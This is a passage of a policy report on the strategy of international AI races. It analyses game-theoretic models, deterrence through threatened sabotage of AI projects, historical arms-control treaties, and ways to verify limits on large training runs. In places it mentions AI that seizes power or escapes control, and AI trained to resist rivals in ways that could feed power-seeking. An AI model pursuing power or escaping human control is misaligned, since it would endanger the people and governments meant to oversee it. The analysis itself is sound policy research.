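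Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would rather hold back together than race, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. The strength of this conclusion depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. Suppose a lasting victory has a value of 1, and destruction, foreign domination and a coup each have a value of 0. If a state racing alone has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each danger, its chance of surviving all three is about 73 per cent. It then prefers joint restraint only if it values a world without superintelligence at more than 0.73. A state that is satisfied with its present position is more likely to do so than one that thinks it is in decline, which is roughly what we would expect from the relative-advantage claim.

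A lone racer would also be under less pressure than two racers, so it could be more careful. Loss of control may therefore be least likely when only one state races, and that case determines whether the game is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the war risk would remain and that a sudden jump is hard to control at any pace. Their argument also applies only to people who accept both premises. It doesn't apply to someone who expects a moderate lead, but that person has much less to gain by racing.

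### Whether the danger is enough to stop a race

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use some of the same ideas in *Against racing to AGI*, but also question how much winning is worth. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, both sides holding back 3, both racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of both racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage.

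They list five dangers: AI that seizes power, deliberate misuse of AI that works as intended, preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical research on making AI follow human intentions would remove only the first. If each danger independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23 per cent, and removing one would reduce it only to about 19 per cent. The other four need laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which can't be hurried much.

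Supporters of racing often say that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of this research consists of testing models for danger, which is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping when a model fails. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it.

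Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers don't quite support their conclusion. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing still never does worse, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order is enough to produce this result.

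The case would be stronger if it recognised that the dangers of a joint race presumably also apply, to some extent, to racing alone, and that cooperation would bring extra benefits that raise the value of joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the point about cooperation themselves, and they also argue that one state's choice affects the other's. Treating the numbers as real amounts, if a rival will race with a probability of 90 per cent when this state races and 30 per cent when it doesn't, racing is worth 1.2 on average and restraint is worth 2.1.

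Their argument therefore depends a good deal on how much rivals react to each other. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI had yet begun. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies gave many models away. On that view, a government that announces a race may prompt another country to become the rival it fears.

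*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a player deploys AGI or waits, and competing players always deploy too early. For example, if a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever deploys it, a state that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow faces that risk whether or not it deploys first today. Deploying first only changes who gets the prize. Making the catastrophe ten times worse adds the same loss to both options.

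Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result for a state whose rival is sure to race, but in their model two cautious states can both hold back if the shared harm is large enough. The disagreement is partly about whether states can keep waiting. A state that thinks somebody will soon deploy AGI gains nothing by waiting, however much it fears the harm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes making AI developers legally liable for harm. Having to pay for smaller disasters could deter a company from deploying an unsafe system. This would also reduce the risk of extinction, because the same kind of failure would cause both. Liability might work for companies, but it would be hard for any court to make a powerful government pay.

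### Why both sides might choose sabotage

In the models so far, rivals can race or hold back. Root adds the option of damaging the other side's economy or AI programme. He begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The economy grows fastest if both cooperate, but the stable result is that each sabotages the other.

A government that cared only about its own growth would have little reason to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country would grow by 4, and that sabotage costs the saboteur 1 and the victim 3:

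| What happens | This country's growth | Rival's growth | Value if the gap counts fully (*k* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sabotages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only this country sabotages | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Both sabotage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival sabotages | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Sabotage always lowers this country's growth. But under Grieco's formula with any *k* above 0.5, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. If both governments think this way, neither country grows. Concern about relative position is one way to get Root's result. The same result can arise if a government values only its own safety and fears, as in Powell's argument, that its rival will turn faster growth into weapons.

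Root then adds three complications that each make competition worse. The first is "wonder weapons", sudden military breakthroughs that come with AGI and make falling behind more dangerous. The second is repetition, which often helps cooperation, as Oye explained, but doesn't in this race, perhaps because a country that loses ground in one round is weaker in all the later ones. The third is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, which gives an advantage to whoever moves first.

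Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. In the example above, suppose that sabotage by either side creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 2. Sabotaging alone is then worth 3, less than the 4 from cooperation. A country that expects sabotage should still respond in kind, because it gets −2 if it does and −3 if it doesn't. The shared danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which cooperation requires each side to expect the other to cooperate.

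Because the danger builds up, the result also depends on how far ahead a government looks. A 2 per cent annual risk comes to about 8 per cent over a four-year term and 33 per cent over 20 years. A president who thinks only about the next election might see a prisoner's dilemma where a longer-serving official sees a trust dilemma.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of sabotage alone might also keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They compare their idea to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through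 AI would expect them to sabotage its project. They might secretly corrupt a model's training, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

The threat of sabotage can deter a state by reducing the expected benefit of seeking dominance below the cost. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 30, and rivals have a three in four chance of wrecking it. The expected benefit is 25, so the state doesn't start. If better defences cut the chance of sabotage to one in two, the expected benefit rises to 50 and the state goes ahead.

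Root's first game suggests a problem with MAIM. A threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state can avoid sabotage by holding back. But if states gain from sabotage whatever their rivals do, a state that gives up its project will be sabotaged anyway, so it might as well continue. MAIM therefore needs governments to be what Grieco calls defensive positionalists, which want to stop a rival from dominating them but don't see weakening it as a goal in itself.

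Other critics doubt that anyone could carry out the threat. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could do so without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025). Few governments would believe that a rival would start a nuclear war over a training run, so if Mazarr is right, the threat is barely credible. The risk of war that Katzke and Futerman describe would also shrink, because they expect rivals to consider limited cyber or conventional attacks, which Mazarr thinks would not work.

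Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study, mainly because it could buy time, but they see several weaknesses in it. Better algorithms and better chips don't depend on a few large data centres, so sabotage can delay progress but probably can't stop it for good. If projects become hard to hack, the only threat left is a missile attack, and a government might fire on a building because it wrongly believed a secret training run was under way there.

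MAIM also requires leaders on both sides to already think that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that their rivals think so too. A leader who regards it as an ordinary industry would see no reason to expect an attack and would keep building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states would train their AI to watch and resist their rivals, which could encourage the drive for power that makes AI hard to control. But a slower pace would give researchers more time to work on control, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM would make AI safer overall.

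Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI industry, is an alternative to MAIM. The United States would aim to avoid a strategic disaster however the race unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it. It would also develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons and keep as many options open as possible. Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hardening data centres against attack would do little about a system that escaped from one, so Rideout suits people who fear a rival's AI more than their own.

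### What divides these authors

Katzke and Futerman's example of an American government choosing whether to build superintelligence shows where the disagreements lie. The table starts with their numbers and then varies them. An outcome scores 100 if nobody builds superintelligence or if America wins safely, and 0 if control is lost. A safe Chinese victory scores 0 if enmity is 1 and 75 if enmity is 0.25. China's project is as likely to fail as America's.

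| Risk of losing control | Chance that China builds it if America doesn't | Enmity | Score for building | Score for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 25% | 20% | 1 | 75 | 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.25 | 90 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 90 | 84 |

America should build in the first and last rows and hold back in the other two. Two people who agree on the logic can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about one number.

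Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues based their estimate of 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers were judging AI in general, not a hurried national project, and experts have a poor record of forecasting things that have never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there can be no decisive evidence until much more capable systems exist. Governments will therefore have to decide whether to race while the estimate is still a matter of judgement.

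Leaders' decisions depend more on what they believe about the risk than on its true size. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger, but warn that this may be wrong. If, in the worked example of their model near the start of the report, one government believes the shared cost is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the less worried government races. The worried government then gets 1 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it races too. A warning that convinces only one government may therefore not stop either from racing.

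Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing. They cite the 2023 call for a pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, and a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. None of this is direct evidence of what presidents and generals think, and people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up.

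Writers on AI races also differ over how bad a rival's victory would be. Aschenbrenner thinks the free world's survival is at stake, which implies an enmity close to 1. Katzke and Futerman allow that a state may judge subjection and extinction equally bad, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be much worse. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, also thought extinction worse. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first test setting fire to the atmosphere. A government's answer probably depends on who the rival is, so the same leaders might race against China and hold back against Britain.

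Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that a government should rule out strategies that carry too much risk of irreversible catastrophe and pursue national advantage only through those that remain, rather than weigh the two against each other. A government that refused any strategy with more than a 1 per cent chance of losing control would not build in any row of the table, even where building scores higher. It would still face the chance that China built superintelligence, so it would have to lower that chance in some other way, such as bargaining.

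## What agreements are possible between powers that seek advantage

A government that refuses to race still needs its rivals to hold back, and without using force, it can get that only through an agreement. If every party judges an agreement by how it affects its own position, some obvious proposals fail.

### Freezing the gap

A freeze holds both sides at their current capability. Suppose North's AI capability is 10 and South's is 7, so a freeze would fix North's lead at 3. If both expect the lead to shrink to 1 without an agreement, North wants the freeze and South refuses it. If both expect the lead to grow to 5, South wants it and North refuses. When both sides care only about their relative position and share the same forecast, one of them will refuse a freeze unless they expect the gap to stay the same.

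Leading powers usually like freezes more than followers do, because copying is easier than inventing and followers tend to catch up. Both sides can still want a freeze if they disagree about the future, as when North fears that its lead will shrink and South fears that North's lead will grow. If each thinks it is about to win, both refuse.

Racing also costs money and brings danger. Suppose both sides expect a race to shrink North's lead to 1, and the expense and danger are as bad for each side as losing 1 unit of relative position. South would then end at −2 by racing and −3 under the freeze, so it still refuses the freeze. But both would prefer any agreed lead between 0 and 2 to a race. North could compensate South by handing over 1 unit of capability, which would leave them at 9 and 8 and spare both the expense and danger of racing. If the expense and danger were as bad as losing 3 units,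 South would accept the freeze without compensation. Fearon points out that almost every attempt at cooperation starts with a choice between several deals that both sides would accept, and here they would have to bargain over the size of the lead.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a deal of this kind. It limited British, American and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen bases in places such as the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty is also evidence against the strong version of the relative-advantage claim, since the United States could have outbuilt everyone but accepted equality with Britain, largely because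 Congress didn't want to pay for the ships.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer took shape and why it failed.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, wrote the first detailed American plan for controlling atomic weapons. In November 1945 he proposed that countries first share basic science, then accept inspections, and that America finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded the following March that inspections would not be enough. It wanted an international authority to own all uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system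 collapsed.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch put his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

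Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because Washington would learn Soviet secrets early and could then walk away, having given up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

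If the Soviet Union agrees to a survey in exchange for American disarmament, whichever side receives its part first can gain by leaving. Suppose a map of Soviet mines and plants is worth 2 to the United States, and American bombs are worth 5. If the survey comes first, the United States can leave with a gain of 2. If disarmament comes first, the Soviet Union can refuse the survey, and the United States has lost 5. Splitting the survey and the disarmament into ten small steps each would reduce what either side could gain by leaving partway. But the Soviet Union could not take back the map, while American engineers would still know how to build a bomb.

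The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Baruch made the veto his main objection, although critics such as Acheson thought the veto hardly mattered, because a serious violation would end in a threat of war whatever the voting rules.

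The commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and a history of the bomb project by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown the Soviet Union's enemies where to strike. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb by August 1945. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic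 Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, much sooner than most American planners had expected.

If Stalin preferred his own bomb to any form of joint control, the two countries were in deadlock and a fairer sequence of steps would not have saved the plan. He probably did, but historians have fewer Soviet sources than American ones and cannot be certain. The behaviour of both governments fits the weak version of the claim well, except that Acheson's committee seriously tried to design a way to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. Support for cooperation in Washington was shallow, though. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support it only after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets.

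Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rough equality between the superpowers would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. America and China are much closer in AI than America and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. But AI is harder to inspect, and more of it may always be useful, whereas extra warheads add little once a state is sure it can strike back.

### Keeping others out

Twenty-two years later the superpowers did agree on a nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep theirs, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other states from getting the bomb, much as two dominant companies might collude to keep out competitors.

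Agreement is possible even between powers that care a great deal about position. Suppose a superpower gains 1 if one of its own allies gets the bomb and loses 2 if an ally of its rival does. If both let their allies arm, each ends at −1, and if both restrain them, each stays at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the superpowers played it for decades, and international inspectors could show each that the other's allies were complying. Neither superpower lost ground to the other, because it was third countries that went without the bomb.

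Several episodes support this account. In 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and American and European pressure helped stop it. The United States also pushed its partners South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work on nuclear weapons. But rivalry outweighed collusion in the 1980s, when the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan while Pakistan worked on a bomb, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

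About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The superpowers' efforts are only part of the reason. Many states had their own reasons not to build a bomb. It is expensive and may tempt a neighbour to build one too, and some states relied on American protection.

In a similar deal over AI, the United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else. This would be easier to reach than a limit on their own models, but it would not slow the race between them.

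### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered help with civilian nuclear power to the states that gave up the bomb. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain for AI, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

In one model of a race between a leader and a laggard, paying the laggard to stop fails. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to go on paying, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't work either, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. Ukraine's experience shows what can happen when the weaker side has no such threat. In 1994 it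 agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and assurances about its borders, and 20 years later Russia seized Crimea.

Stafford and Trager find that when being first brings large rewards, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. An example much simpler than their model shows why. Winning is worth 10, and a laggard that races also gains 1 from ordinary uses of its research. To give up racing, it must therefore receive at least 1 plus its expected winnings. The leader loses half as much from sharing as the laggard gains, and it can share at most 4 without giving away the dangerous technology itself.

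| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What it needs to stay out | Cost to the leader | Leader's expected loss if it races | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Leader won't share |
| 20% | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Bargain |
| 40% | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | Leader has too little to share |

They also find that the bargain can survive when neither side can fully check the other's compliance.

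The bargain backfires if the shared technology helps with the forbidden one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. With AI, the leader would have to share something valuable that doesn't improve the laggard's most dangerous models, such as finished medical tools. If it chose badly and the race resumed, the two would be closer together, which makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

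### Bans that bind the strong as well

Treaties in which powerful states give up their own weapons fit the claim less well. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons for every member.

Relative advantage can partly explain Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who advised the government, argued that these weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, so America was better off if nobody developed them. Nixon also had a nuclear arsenal to fall back on. America therefore lost little relative advantage by giving up germ weapons, although moral disgust and doubts about whether they would be useful in battle also mattered.

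The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting rules for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and might expose defence research and company secrets.

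The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. The American chemical industry supported joining, partly because it feared losing up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. Chemical weapons had become much less useful to states with precise missiles, so the powers were giving up something they could spare. The industry's support is also evidence that companies can want a treaty for commercial reasons, regardless of its effect on their country's rank.

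### The transparency-security trade-off

The American objection of 2001 is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but may also reveal things its enemies can use. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

Suppose a working agreement saves each side 10. Cheating is worth 25 to a side that gets away with it and nothing to a side that doesn't, so cheating pays unless inspectors catch at least 60 per cent of cheats. The table gives the value of the secrets that each level of inspection would expose:

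| Inspection | Cheats caught | Secrets lost if the weapon has its own sites | Secrets lost if the weapon is mixed with everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 30% | 1 | 4 |
| Moderate | 70% | 4 | 12 |
| Thorough | 90% | 8 | 20 |

If the weapon has its own sites, moderate inspection prevents cheating and costs less than the agreement saves. If it shares sites with other activities, light inspection doesn't prevent cheating, and anything heavier costs more than the agreement saves. The two sides then go on arming, even though each would prefer an agreement that both kept.

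One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, although Iraq had already destroyed most of its banned weapons. He had reason to worry about what the inspectors would reveal. American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings. After his capture, he said he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was.

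### Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals a great deal when the technology is widespread. A technology that meets both conditions falls into what they call the dead zone for arms control.

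One argument against creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, is that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and a developer can quickly retrain it for a new task. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examined its AI models, training data and methods of use might learn a lot about both its army and its companies.

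Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep AI-enabled weapons recognisable rather than control AI itself. Policy has made similar technologies easier to tell apart before. American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles looked much alike in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood in the open. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or explain its decisions in ways an auditor can follow. Members would sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

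A weakness of this plan is that a watermark identifies only the systems whose makers chose to add one. A cheat would leave it out, so inspectors would still have to look inside supposedly civilian systems. American policy has also gone in the opposite direction. The Defense Department is hurrying commercial models into military use, and it pressured Anthropic to remove limits.

### Could a superintelligence project be easier to spot?

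Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think a treaty against superintelligence could. In their view, building superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which are visible by satellite without anyone entering them. And because superintelligence would not exist yet, no army or industry would depend on it. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping the computers that train the largest models separate from those that run military AI.

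They add that the benefits of such a treaty would be large enough for states to risk exposing some secrets. In the example above, if joint restraint were worth 30, it would be worth more than successful cheating. The two sides would then be in a trust dilemma, and inspection would only have to reassure each side that the other also preferred joint restraint.

Katzke and Futerman's case is strongest for a secret government project in the desert and weaker if superintelligence comes from companies that train each commercial model to be somewhat better than the last. Satellite images can show the building, but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

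Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Spread over ten sites, they would draw 14 megawatts at each and look like ordinary data centres. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, 12,500 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later, so a fixed limit would become less effective each year.

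### Checking chips and data centres

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to see more than a satellite can. Some need no permission, such as monitoring electricity use, customs records and company finances, or protecting whistleblowers. Others need access to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The rest depend on chips that could report their location or activity.

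A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could help show whether a chip has left the country that bought it, but not what the chip is computing.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors could later retrieve. Developers would keep records proving how they had trained the model, and governments would track chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. Most chips now in use lack the necessary features, and parts of the method need more research. The method would also miss improvements that developers make after training.

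Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, but tracking features that would reassure the United States have alarmed China. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access. Nvidia denied that it did.

Several weak methods of catching cheats may do better together than any one of them alone. If four methods each catch 30 per cent of cheats and fail independently, together they will catch 76 per cent. But they would not fail independently, because a hidden stock of chips would defeat several of them at once.

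### What an agreement would have to achieve

Powers that seek advantage will sign an agreement only if each expects to be at least as well placed with it as without it. The agreement will last only if neither side can gain much by cheating before the other finds out and responds. If inspectors need two months to discover a secret project and the honest side needs three more to restart its own, the cheat gets a five-month lead. A government might accept that risk at the ordinary pace of research. If AI made research 40 times faster, the lead would be worth almost 17 years of ordinary progress, and no careful government would accept the risk. Vaynman and Volpe set a similar condition for their cartel, which assumes that a secret lead would be short and its benefits limited.

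Each side could shorten the delay by keeping its researchers and chips ready to restart. But a rival might take that readiness for a plan to cheat, and the staff would want something to do.

Agreements that require less of each side are easier to keep. Michael Mazarr suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each invests enough to avoid falling far behind. They could also work together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. These measures would change neither side's position much and would not require inspectors inside laboratories. They would not slow the race, though, and Mazarr's confidence in them depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually.

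All of this treats what states want as fixed. Some constructivist scholars of international relations object that dealings between states can change it. Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worried Americans less than five North Korean ones, because Americans saw Britain as a friend. In Grieco's terms, *k* is low between friends, and constructivists hope that cooperation can lower it. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as wrong, even against opponents such as North Vietnam that had none to retaliate with. A realist could answer that American leaders also feared a wider war and setting a precedent for other states.

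The treaty limiting missile defences is a more hopeful example for AI because opinion changed quickly. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defences saved lives and were no cause for alarm. American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that defences would only drive each side to build more missiles, and in 1972 Moscow signed a treaty that almost banned missile defences. The political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes the change to the spread of these ideas. The Soviet Union also stood to gain from limits because the United States was ahead in the technology. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

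## The United States and China as a test of the claim

American officials name China as the country to beat in AI, so testing the claim on these two governments doesn't require guessing who the rival is. Both countries are also far ahead of all others. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent.

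If the relative-advantage claim is right, each government should do four things:

1. Fund or permit its own AI.
2. Deny the other side chips, models or materials, even at some cost to itself.
3. Accept talks that cost it no position.
4. Refuse limits that the other side could evade.

The first prediction is a weak test, because almost any government would support an industry it expected to grow. Suppose a state that cares about position has a 95 per cent chance of supporting the industry, and a state that cares only about growth has a 90 per cent chance. That support would then be almost no evidence for the claim. If their chances of giving up export sales were 80 and 20 per cent, seeing a state give up those sales would favour the claim by four to one.

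The third and fourth predictions carry a different risk, because together they could explain a government's behavior whether or not it signed an agreement. To prevent that, we can ask whether a measure would make either side change its plans. If a government agreed to change its plans with no way to check that its rival had done the same, that would count against the claim.

### Support at home

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. In it, the president calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. Many of the plan's more than 90 actions remove rules, speed up permits for data centres or promote American AI abroad.

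The government pays for little of the work. According to Segal, Washington put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Allowing companies to do the work is a kind of support, so it fits the prediction, but it costs the government so little that it is weak evidence of motive. Some of the support also has uses that don't depend on a rival. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research on fusion, new materials and other subjects at the national laboratories. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but cheap fusion power would be valuable even without a rivalry with China.

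China's government spends more directly. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called AI a new focus of international competition. In May 2024 the state put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of its chip investment fund. The fund began in 2014, eight years before the American export controls, although it looks like a response to them.

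The newer "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI adopted. The State Council wants 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's workforce is shrinking, so its government would have reason to want this even without competition from the United States.

### What each side withholds

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, came close to stating the claim as policy. He said that a lead of a couple of generations in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

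The controls followed in October. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* describes them as the biggest change in decades to American policy on technology exports to China. The Commerce Department tightened them a year later because Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was making chips just under the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that rule, which left Chinese companies free to rent computing power in places such as Singapore.

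On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Commerce also added licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

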